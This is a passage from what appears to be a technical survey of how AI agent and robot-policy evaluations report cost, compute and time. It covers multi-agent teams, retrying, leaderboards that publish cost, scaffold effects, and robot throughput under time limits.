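The teams clearly outperformed the vote only on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and only with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a team by hand for a synthetic financial task, which involves finding several investors' trades in long price tables and working out who reached a profit target first. One agent extracts the data for each investor, another does the calculations, and ordinary code compares the results. With most models, this team gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than either the vote or the automatic designs. The cost figures exclude the experts' time, which is a fixed cost like that of the HotPotQA search.

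*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, reports the largest gain. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. On a financial analysis benchmark, the single agent averaged 34.9% and a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%. The coordinator could have one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assess operations, then combine their findings.

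Even a team whose members exchanged no messages scored 57% higher than the single agent on these tasks, in relative terms. This is close to running one agent several times and merging the results, so most of the gain did not depend on coordination. Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agent the same total number of iterations, but report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance, which makes them more expensive for a buyer who pays by the token.

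On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. On SWE-bench Verified, teams scored 2% to 15% lower than the single agent.

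Kim and colleagues derived from these results a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt when it solves more. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer-service conversations. The team of agents had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the team's output tokens in each conversation, basing the limit on how many the single agent used when unrestricted. They did not count input tokens because the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same text several times.

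The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and type of business, and tied in the other. In the two where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a limit, it at best drew level, using 5.5 times as many tokens. These results probably understate how well teams can perform. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclosed the flaw and built a fix, but did not repeat the full experiment with it. When a different model simulated the customer, the tie became a ten-point lead for the team.

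A team can also win a comparison at matched compute and still perform poorly. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for each question among five agents, so that none could answer alone. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote among 30 separate attempts scored 1.0% with nearly the same number of tokens. But random guessing among the four options would score 25%, and a single agent that saw all the evidence scored 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. Splitting information among agents makes sense only when something prevents one agent from having all of it.

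### A different agent or another run

Instead of making agents cooperate, a developer can run two different agents separately in the hope that each solves tasks the other misses. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) tested this with two versions of a software-repair agent. One could run any command in a shell, the usual text interface to a computer. The other had a debugger, which pauses a program so that the agent can inspect it. The versions were otherwise the same, except that the debugger agent had to use its debugger before editing. Each version attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times with each of two models.

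They introduced a measure called pass_X@k, the chance that at least one of k different agents succeeds when each makes one attempt. If one agent succeeds in c₁ of its n attempts at a task and another in c₂ of n, the estimate for the pair is

pass_X@2 = 1 − (n − c₁)(n − c₂) / n²

The fraction is the share of all pairings, one attempt from each agent, in which both fail.

| Attempts per task | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
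|---|---|---|
| One with the shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One with the debugger | 40.3% | 49.6% |
| Two with the shell | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| One with each | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Two with the debugger | 47.8% | 55.9% |

Of the 500 tasks, a debugger attempt with Nemotron solves on average 18 that a shell attempt missed, while a second shell attempt solves 30. Most of the debugger's apparent specialisation is therefore ordinary variation between runs, which a researcher who ran each agent once could mistake for a strength on a particular kind of bug. Magnuson and colleagues point to an earlier debugging agent, InspectCoder, whose developers ran each system once and reported 33 tasks that it solved and four rivals did not.

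The mixed pair has to beat the better of the two same-agent pairs, because it will almost always beat their average. If two agents solve a task with probabilities a and b, one attempt from each fails with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which is never more than the average of the same-agent pairs' failure probabilities, (1 − a)² and (1 − b)². With GPT-OSS, the mixed pair scores 60.0%, well above the same-agent average of 56.3%, but two shell attempts do better.

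Magnuson and colleagues matched the number of attempts and the limits on each attempt, but not the number of tokens used. Matching tokens would probably have widened the gap for GPT-OSS, which used about twice as many tokens per solved task with the debugger. The result may not apply to other models or tools. Training may have included far more shell use than debugger use, and only 22 of the tasks required changes to three or more files, where a debugger might be most useful.

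### Retrying as a legitimate method

*AI Agents That Matter* describes retrying as one of the "scientifically meaningless methods" that can raise accuracy. Retrying does little to explain why a new design works, but it can still be worth buying. Where a program can check the answers, warming, which retries at increasing temperatures, raised GPT-4's success rate from 89.6% to 93.2% for 27% more money. The extra solutions are as useful to a buyer as any that a debugger might have found.

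If retrying is a legitimate method, though, every competitor must be allowed to use it. An agent that can run tests to decide whether to try again has an advantage over one that must submit its first answer, and *PACE* requires evaluators to give any outside verifier to both sides. In the HumanEval experiment all the agents could run the example tests, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But Kapoor and colleagues did not restart elaborate agents such as LDB from scratch at rising temperatures when their programs failed, as they did with GPT-4. Restarting LDB this way might have beaten both LDB alone and warming.

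Some tasks also cannot be retried. An agent that has cancelled the wrong customer's flight cannot restore the earlier state and try again, so a design that prevented such mistakes could justify using several times as many tokens. Yang and Shi looked for this benefit in their customer-service team and found no measurable reduction in wrongful changes to the database.

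## Leaderboards that publish cost

Someone choosing among dozens of models needs results for more systems than these experiments cover. Some leaderboards now list a cost beside every score. A team at Princeton University runs one for agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average. Earlier results would not have allowed the same comparison, because four or more of these models had been tested in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

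### How HAL records cost

To test an agent on HAL, a developer wraps it in a short Python function that accepts a task and returns an answer. HAL's software can run hundreds of virtual machines in parallel. It gives each task its own label, logs every model call and the tokens it used, and calculates the cost by multiplying the token counts by the provider's prices. The HAL paper uses prices from 24 September 2025. Readers can enter other prices on the website to recalculate the totals, as *AI Agents That Matter* had proposed.

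Kapoor and colleagues found logging difficult because providers count tokens in different ways, some replace the model behind a name without notice, and resellers may serve a compressed copy under the original name. A later customer may therefore be unable to buy the exact model HAL tested. HAL does not report how long agents take, because running so many at once causes delays that ordinary users would not see.

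The dollar figures can also be higher than what a customer pays. *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's results page for a benchmark in which agents reproduce the findings of published papers, states that its costs don't account for caching, which can cut an agent's bill severalfold.

### Which models reach the frontier

The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, on seven benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort, on four each.

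A place on the frontier does not make a model good, since a very cheap model is hard to beat on cost. *ScienceAgentBench*, HAL's page for a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, puts Gemini 2.0 Flash on the frontier with a success rate of 12.7%. These are some of the entries that use the benchmark's own scaffold, with the cost per success worked out from the totals:

| Model and effort setting | Tasks solved | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per success |
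|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 34 | 33.3% | $11.69 | $0.34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 31 | 30.4% | $11.74 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5, medium | 31 | 30.4% | $18.26 | $0.59 |
| o4-mini, low | 28 | 27.5% | $3.95 | $0.14 |
| o4-mini, high | 28 | 27.5% | $11.18 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 12.7% | $0.19 | $0.01 |

In the preprint of the HAL paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used this benchmark to show why cost matters. GPT-5 scored 30%, and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The final version gives 30% for both models, apparently by mistake, since HAL's table agrees with the preprint. The two models differ by three tasks, and HAL ran each model once, so another run could easily close or widen the gap. GPT-5 was also a weak comparison, because o3 solved more of the same tasks for less money.

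Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) lists two systems that both score 9.2% on SciCode, where agents write scientific algorithms, but differ 64-fold in cost. Running o3 with a tool-using scaffold cost $111.11, while running o4-mini at low effort with a simple scaffold called Zero Shot cost $1.74.

Measuring tokens instead of dollars changes which models look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and dollar cost in one of eight benchmarks, and on the frontier for accuracy and token use in three. At the time, it cost $15 per million input tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25.

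### Changing the scaffold or the reasoning effort

To show how much scaffolds matter, Kapoor and colleagues cite two entries on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. But the two entries also use different models, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

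CORE-Bench Hard gives cleaner comparisons because HAL tested the same models in two scaffolds: CORE-Agent, which was written for the benchmark's tasks, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general tool for programmers.

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% for $169 | 77.8% for $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% for $412 | 42.2% for $332 |

Claude Code lowered the cost for both models, but it nearly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate and reduced Opus 4.1's. Opus 4.1's drop was four tasks in a single run, so it may be chance, but Opus 4.5's gain is too large for chance to explain. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, submitted the new scaffold after HAL had published Opus 4.5's original score of 42.2%. When the team corrected grading errors by hand, the new score reached 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved. The original score had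 far understated what Opus 4.5 could do, even though HAL had reported its cost, scaffold and full logs.

HAL's team also built one general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones on CORE-Bench Hard and a set of software repair tasks. The specialised scaffolds scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, while the general one was cheaper in 20 of 24.

The most widely noticed finding concerns reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The abstract of the HAL paper says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The results are slightly weaker, because higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and some of those 21 were ties. If the setting had no effect and ties never occurred, a count of 21 or more would still occur about one time in five. The evidence is therefore better read as a failure to find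 a reliable benefit from higher effort than as proof that it lowers accuracy.

The high setting was also modest. It allowed Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues tested budgets of millions of tokens. The comparison still matters to buyers, who may be paying for extra reasoning that doesn't improve results. On ScienceAgentBench, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the cost and left the score unchanged.

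HAL has since grown to 26,597 runs, but Princeton University has paused adding new models, so readers can't use it to choose among models released in 2026. The team now concentrates on reliability. Its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* rates 15 agents on two benchmarks, using twelve measures that include consistency from run to run. It finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability.

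### The o3 preview and its bill

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, began requiring cost figures after one expensive result. Its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In December 2024, OpenAI let the foundation test a preview of its o3 model at two compute settings. The preview scored 75.7% on a partly hidden set of puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, according to a statement by co-founder François Chollet (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

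The extra 11.8 points amount to about five points for each tenfold increase in compute. Willison reports in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting scored 82.8% on 400 public puzzles for $6,677, or $17 a puzzle. The high-compute setting scored 91.5%, but OpenAI had not disclosed its cost. If the cost grew in proportion to the compute, it came to about $1.1 million, or some $33,000 for each additional puzzle solved. According to the researcher Toby Ord, cited by Dataconomy, the high setting needed 1,024 attempts per task to reach its best score, so that score isn't comparable with another model's first-try rate.

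ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that anyone reporting performance would now have to report efficiency too, and that it would use dollars as a first approximation. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so ARC Prize later recalculated its cost figures at $80 per million tokens, the price of a related model, o3-pro.

The Decoder reported that the o3 released to customers scored 41% at its low setting, while the preview had scored 76% at its lower one. Both the model and the compute had changed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of either, but it does show that buyers could learn little from the December headline about the product they would get. In the same round of tests, o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents a task. The older o1-pro had needed about $11 a task to reach that score.

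### Cost per task on the ARC Prize leaderboard

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Lines connect one model's results at several reasoning levels, and they typically flatten as reasoning time increases. Each line shows roughly how a model's score changes with budget, but only at the few settings the developer provides. Entries in the foundation's public competition have a much tighter limit of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

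ARC Prize now also quotes prices in its announcements. Its review of 2025 reported that the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, for $0.20 per task. The best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% for $2.20 per task. The competition entry, a small team's specialised system, scored lower but cost one-eleventh as much per task.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a score that compares an agent's number of actions with a human baseline, so an agent that reaches the goal after many wasted moves loses credit. Because the score counts moves in the game rather than compute, an agent could reason for a million tokens before every move without lowering its score, so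 the dollar figure beside it is still needed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

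The adapted run scored higher and cost less. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts its cost at $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the standard run. The standard run used maximum reasoning effort and the adapted run used high, so the setup doesn't account for the whole saving. The model's 96.7% score in the adapted setup with reasoning switched off is clearer evidence of the setup's effect. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both setups, the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens.

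The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar gap, scoring 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Both scores are useful, because the standard setup treats every developer's model alike and the adapted one is closer to what an OpenAI customer could achieve. But comparing one developer's adapted score with another model's standard score is misleading. The Next Web reports that people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in this way with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured under different conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results by setup.

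### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, ranks them by an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks. In September 2026, version 4.3 of the index covered ten. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* also gives each model a cost per task. For each benchmark, the company adds up the cost of all the tokens at their separate prices: new input, text written to the cache, text read from the cache, reasoning and the final answer. It divides this by the number of tasks and weights the result as the index does. If benchmark i costs C_i dollars in total, has n_i tasks and has weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, then

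cost per task = Σ w_i · C_i / n_i

Suppose an index contained two equally weighted benchmarks, one with 100 tasks that cost $50 to run and one with 1,000 tasks that cost $30. Their costs per task are 50 cents and 3 cents, so the index figure is the average, 26.5 cents. Dividing the total bill by the total number of tasks would give 7.3 cents. Equal weighting keeps a benchmark with many short questions from dominating the figure, but the result isn't the price of any real task. A buyer whose work resembles the second benchmark would pay far less.

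The calculation is based on the tokens each model actually used, so a model with low prices can still turn out expensive if it writes three times as much as others. The calculation also includes the discount for cached text, which HAL's figures for CORE-Bench Hard leave out.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched the index score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than three months earlier, so the cost of reaching that score fell nearly sevenfold in that time, much faster than Epoch AI's average of 13-fold a year. One striking pair of models can't establish a trend, though, and the 15% figure alone doesn't show how much of the saving came from lower prices and how much from using fewer tokens.

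The index changes often. In the first week of September, the company published version 4.2 and then version 4.3, which replaced one benchmark and updated another. Version 5 followed in October. Each change can alter a model's cost per task even if the model and its price stay the same, so two figures are comparable only if they come from the same version.

### Best-of-three scores with the cost beside them

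A cost figure can mislead if it covers only part of the work behind a score. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 long tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a small model. Each run could last between two and 12 hours, and a program scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

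| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three attempts | 0.739 | 0.663 |
| Best of three attempts | 0.790 | 0.772 |
| Average cost of one attempt | $89.90 | $16.50 |
| Cost of all three attempts | $269.70 | $49.50 |

Opus 4.7 narrowly has the highest best-of-three score. Li and colleagues list these scores beside costs of $89.90 for Opus 4.7 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5, and describe GPT-5.5 as a close alternative for much less money. But those costs are averages per attempt, and finding the best of three means paying for all of them. The bottom row gives the total for three attempts, which shows that Opus 4.7's lead of 0.018 costs an extra $220 per task.

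In the same table, three attempts with GPT-5.5 cost $49.50 and the best of them scores 0.772, while one attempt with Opus 4.7 costs $89.90 and averages 0.739. A user who can measure the results and keep the best would do better with GPT-5.5. This is often possible on tasks like these, because a program's speed is easy to time. A user who has to accept the first result would get a higher average score from Opus 4.7. Reporting only the best of three attempts hides much of this difference in consistency. Across all seven models, the gap between the strongest and weakest was 0.237 on average scores and 0.122 on best scores.

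Li and colleagues calculated costs using the full price for all input, without cache discounts, so actual bills would be lower. They also ran every model in Claude Code, which Anthropic built. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 gave steadier results in its own scaffold, though its best-of-three score barely changed. Its average in the main comparison may therefore be somewhat too low.

### One model at three prices

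The records of CocoaBench, a benchmark for general digital assistants, show how far the cost of a single model can vary. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a shared repository of evaluation results, list them by scaffold:

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate | Average time per task | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 45.1% | 378 seconds | $111 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 45.1% | 502 seconds | $166 |
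| GPT-5.4 | Cocoa Agent | 36.6% | 597 seconds | $342 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 34.0% | 694 seconds | $301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 25.5% | 674 seconds | $195 |

GPT-5.4 solved fewer tasks with Cocoa Agent than with Codex and cost three times as much, or 3.8 times as much per success. Codex and OpenClaw tied on success, so only the time and cost columns separate them. Without those columns, a reader might also attribute the 36.6% success rate with Cocoa Agent to GPT-5.4 alone, even though the same model did better with Codex at a third of the cost.

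Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved a third more tasks in OpenClaw than in Claude Code but cost 55% more overall, so each success cost about 16% more. These differences could come from longer instructions, extra steps or poor use of the cache, but the cause can't be determined from the records.

### Prices, effort settings and missing runs

A leaderboard's frontier can shift when a provider changes its prices, even if no agent is rerun. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. At the original price, o3's run on ScienceAgentBench would have cost about $58 instead of $11.69, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which o3 now beats on both success and cost, would have been on the frontier among the models in the table above.

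Token counts don't change when prices do, and they can give a very different impression from dollars. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks, Snorkel AI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 68.1% for $4,997 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 63.3% for $4,874. The costs were almost equal, but Opus 5.5 used 8.7 billion tokens and GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 billion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 15.7% for $386 and used 14.9 billion tokens, more than either. Scale Labs reports only output tokens beside its pass rates, which leaves out input tokens, usually most of an agent's total.

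Snorkel AI ran these three models at an effort setting called "max", but each developer decides what its own settings do, and OpenAI does not disclose how many tokens its settings allow. Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at six settings, the highest called "max", and Gemini 3.8 Flash at three, the highest called "high". Testers also add their own definitions. HAL's "high" allowed Claude models 4,096 reasoning tokens, while ARC Prize's result for Opus 4.5 used a setting of 64,000. Comparing two developers' models at the same label therefore does not equalise compute, and a model may look expensive only because its developer's "high" allows more compute.

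Leaderboards also have to choose which scaffold to run each model in. Scale Labs tests each leading commercial model both in its developer's scaffold and in a common one, mini-SWE-agent. This doubles the work, but it lets readers see how much of a model's lead remains when all the models use the same scaffold.

Leaderboards cover expensive systems least well, because somebody has to pay for the runs. HAL's team left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web when they estimated that testing it would cost $20,000. ARC Prize states on its leaderboard that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That rule would exclude both of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs if the foundation applied it to them. Such limits are reasonable for a public service, but they mean that a frontier may end at the evaluator's budget and not show what a user with more money could achieve.

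*FrontierCS 2* uses the recorded cost of every run to draw a budget curve for each agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, a difference that a plot with a single point per system can hide. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because the paper has only lower bounds for its costs, and pricing its tokens differently could put another model ahead.

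## Learned robot policies: time limits, retries and throughput

Leaderboards count an agent's effort in dollars or tokens. For a robot, time is often the scarcer resource.

A learned robot policy is a trained model that turns camera images into movements. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which people record by steering the robot through a task. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy receives images from three cameras, the joint and gripper positions of two arms, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It returns a short series of movements, called an action chunk, which the arms carry out at 50 commands a second.

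In a trial, a person sets out the objects and starts the policy, which runs until it succeeds, makes a mistake it can't undo or reaches a time limit. Amin and colleagues allowed 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or make a double espresso, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a box. Human raters judged the results. Most of the box failures were timeouts, so a longer limit would probably have raised the policy's success rate.

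### Time limits and repeated grasps

A time limit also restricts how often a robot can retry a failed movement. Suppose each grasp takes 20 seconds and has a 60% chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. The success rate is 60% with a 25-second limit, which allows one grasp, and 94% with a 60-second limit, which allows three. The gain is smaller if the robot keeps making the same mistake, or if a separate rule allows fewer grasps than the time limit does.

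When tasks have time limits, speed alone can raise a success rate. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy at two speeds on 120 simulated tasks with time limits. It succeeded in 46.2% of attempts at its normal speed and 53.3% when they played its movements 1.9 times as fast. To separate skill from speed, they compare policies moving at about the same pace. At roughly double speed, a policy trained on retimed demonstrations succeeded in 57.7% of attempts.

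The controller, the program that turns a policy's commands into motor forces, can matter as much for a robot policy as a scaffold does for a language model. One of Moon and colleagues' policies folded a towel within ten seconds in 4 of 30 trials with a standard controller, and in 29 of 30 with a controller that plans smooth motion within the robot's physical limits.

The time limit can change how much training data appears to be worth. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations from either two experienced or two inexperienced operators. They then calculated how many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair a policy needed to match the success rate of one trained on the experienced pair's demonstrations.

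| Time limit | Placing a square nut on a rod | Moving a can between bins |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 times as many | 1.88 times as many |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 times as many | 1.61 times as many |

On the nut task, the policies trained by inexperienced operators did worse mainly because they were slow. With 100 demonstrations, they succeeded 35% of the time within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, while the other policies rose only from 55% to 57%. Some of the late successes came after the robot had lost the nut and picked it up again. On the can task, most of the gap between the two groups remained at the longer time limit, so slowness explains less of it.

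The choice of time limit affects how much a company should pay for data. The inexperienced operators' nut demonstrations took 1.93 times as long to record as the experienced operators' did. With a 25-second limit, replacing the experienced operators with inexperienced ones saves money only if the inexperienced operators' hourly pay is less than a third of the experienced operators' pay. With a 100-second limit, the threshold is 47%. These figures come from two simulated tasks and four operators, so the multiples may not apply to other work.

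### Success at every deadline

Guo and colleagues let each attempt run for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could score the same attempts at several time limits. Plotting the share of attempts that have succeeded by each moment gives a success-against-deadline curve, which is a budget curve measured in seconds instead of dollars. A buyer with a 40-second production cycle can read off the success rate at 40 seconds, even if the developer's headline figure is based on a 100-second limit.

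*LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conveyor-belt work, includes this curve in its reporting rules. Evaluators must fix the deadlines before they compare policies and may not adjust them for any one policy. So far the curves would be flat, because all five policies tested failed all 360 of their simulated attempts. The policies' developers had adapted them to an older set of household tasks, and nobody had trained them further on the factory tasks.

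### Throughput

Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, with the time spent on failures counted. If a policy has a success rate of s, takes t seconds on average when it succeeds and uses the full limit of L seconds when it fails, then

throughput = 3600·s / (s·t + (1 − s)·L)

The following example compares two invented policies with a limit of 300 seconds.

| | Careful policy | Fast policy |
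|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 85% |
| Average time of a successful attempt | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average time of all attempts | 129 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Completions per hour | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| Failures per hour | 1.4 | 5.6 |

In an hour, the fast policy completes more jobs than the careful one but has four times as many failures. If the robot must wait while a person clears up after each failure, and this takes more than about three minutes, the careful policy has the higher throughput. The careful policy is also the better choice if a failure ruins a part and costs more than about 1.3 times what a completion earns. Speed has no value when work arrives slowly enough for both policies to attempt every part. If 20 parts arrive each hour, for example, the careful policy completes 19 and the fast one 17.

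The time limit affects throughput because it determines how long a failed attempt can last. If all the fast policy's successes come within 90 seconds, stopping every attempt at that point would raise its throughput from 32 completions an hour to 47. Evaluators should therefore publish the limit beside the throughput and say whether the hour includes time for resetting the objects. Adding 30 seconds to every attempt for resetting would cut the two policies' throughput to 21.5 and 24.3 completions an hour.

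A production-line belt that delivers a part every four seconds supplies 900 parts an hour. Sung and colleagues warn against reporting this figure as throughput, which counts only the parts that the robot handles correctly.

### How practice made π∗0.6 faster

Amin and colleagues improved their policy by letting it practise. A second model learned to predict from the camera images how many steps remained in the task, with a large penalty for failure. They used its predictions to label each recorded movement as good or bad, depending on whether it had brought the robot closer to finishing. The policy trained on all the movements with their labels, and at run time it was given the "good" label. Because the labels depended on the number of steps remaining, this training rewarded speed as well as success.

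On T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already close to its maximum before practice, but throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. The first round raised the success rate above 90%. The second mainly made the robot faster, so success rates alone would have shown almost none of that round's improvement.

On espresso and a wider range of laundry, throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half. The espresso policy ended with a success rate above 90%, so it must have started at roughly 80% or better. That improvement raises successes per attempt by only about an eighth, so most of the doubling in throughput must have come from shorter attempts.

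Practice took a lot of robot and human time. For box assembly, each round consisted of 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in to correct it. Throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level only after the second. Like the search for better prompts described earlier, this practice time does not grow with later use.

### Failed and unfinished jobs

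Some papers report only the average time of successful attempts. As with costs averaged over solved tasks, this can make a policy look better when it fails at slow jobs. In Moon and colleagues' towel-folding trials, a policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations averaged 5.41 seconds per success, and one trained on all of them averaged 5.52. But the first folded the towel in 18 of 30 trials and the second in 29. If each failure counts as ten seconds, the first policy completes about 5 folds a minute and the second about 10.

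Moon and colleagues also report success rates and a measure called throughput with regret, which is higher for policies that are both fast and reliable. This measure can be negative, as it was for the policy that folded 4 towels in 30 trials.

Jobs left unfinished when a test ends cause a related problem. Suppose ten boxes arrive at a robot's station. The robot finishes four, after 50, 60, 70 and 80 seconds, and the other six have each been waiting or under way for 100 seconds when the test stops. The finished jobs average 65 seconds, although more than half of all the jobs take over 100. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats the unfinished jobs as censored, a term from medical statistics. The evaluator knows that each took at least 100 seconds but not its full duration, and standard methods can use that partial information.

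A failed job needs different treatment, because a robot that has dropped a part out of reach will never finish the job, however long the test continues. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore records four outcomes: completed, failed, timed out at the job's own limit, and unfinished when the run ended.

### Resets and human help

In most trials, a person resets the scene after each attempt, so the robot's mistakes don't affect later attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* describes seven simulated factory tasks in which nobody resets the scene. Each job starts from the state the last one left, so a container the robot knocks over stays where it fell. Even if mistakes didn't carry over, a policy that succeeds on 95% of jobs would have only a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row (pass^20), and one that succeeds on 99% would have an 82% chance. Holiday Robotics, the company that made the benchmark, has checked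 the scoring with scripted movements but has not yet compared policies on long runs.

People may also help during an attempt. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an operator watched a robot arm and took over when it went wrong, so that the policy could learn from the corrections. Together, the operator and robot completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three precise tasks. The policy did far worse on its own, putting a marker pen into its holder in 38% of test trials after the first round of corrections and 47% after the second.

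The 98% is a fair measure of performance in a workplace where an operator supervises the robot anyway. But it is weak evidence of how the robot would do alone, and a buyer would have to add the operator's wages to the cost. Success rates with human help are therefore more informative when reported with a measure of how much help the robot needed. Ankile and colleagues report the share of time the operator was in control, which generally fell as the policy improved.

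### Computation inside the policy

A policy also takes time to compute each movement. Sung and colleagues list typical speeds: 30 to 100 decisions a second for small policies trained on demonstrations of particular tasks, three to ten for general-purpose models with one to seven billion parameters, and three to seven for larger ones that also predict future video. At five decisions a second, a part on the fastest belt in *LIBERO-Industry* moves 1.6 centimetres between decisions, which is more than the one-centimetre margin the benchmark's fixtures leave around each part.

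Action chunks let the robot keep moving between decisions, but the later movements in a chunk are based on an older image of the scene. Moon and colleagues' controller requests each new chunk early enough that the robot never stops to wait, though a slower computer would still make it act on older images. A simulator can hide the delay by pausing its clock while the policy computes. A success rate measured on a moving belt therefore depends on the policy, controller and computer together, and a buyer with cheaper hardware may not be able to reproduce it.

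Some systems use extra computation to choose among movements. In Ankile and colleagues' method, the policy draws several candidate chunks, a second model called a critic predicts how well each will turn out, and the robot carries out the one with the best prediction. This is best-of-n on a small scale. The choice comes before the robot moves, so nobody has to undo the rejected candidates, but the choice relies on a prediction instead of a test of the result.

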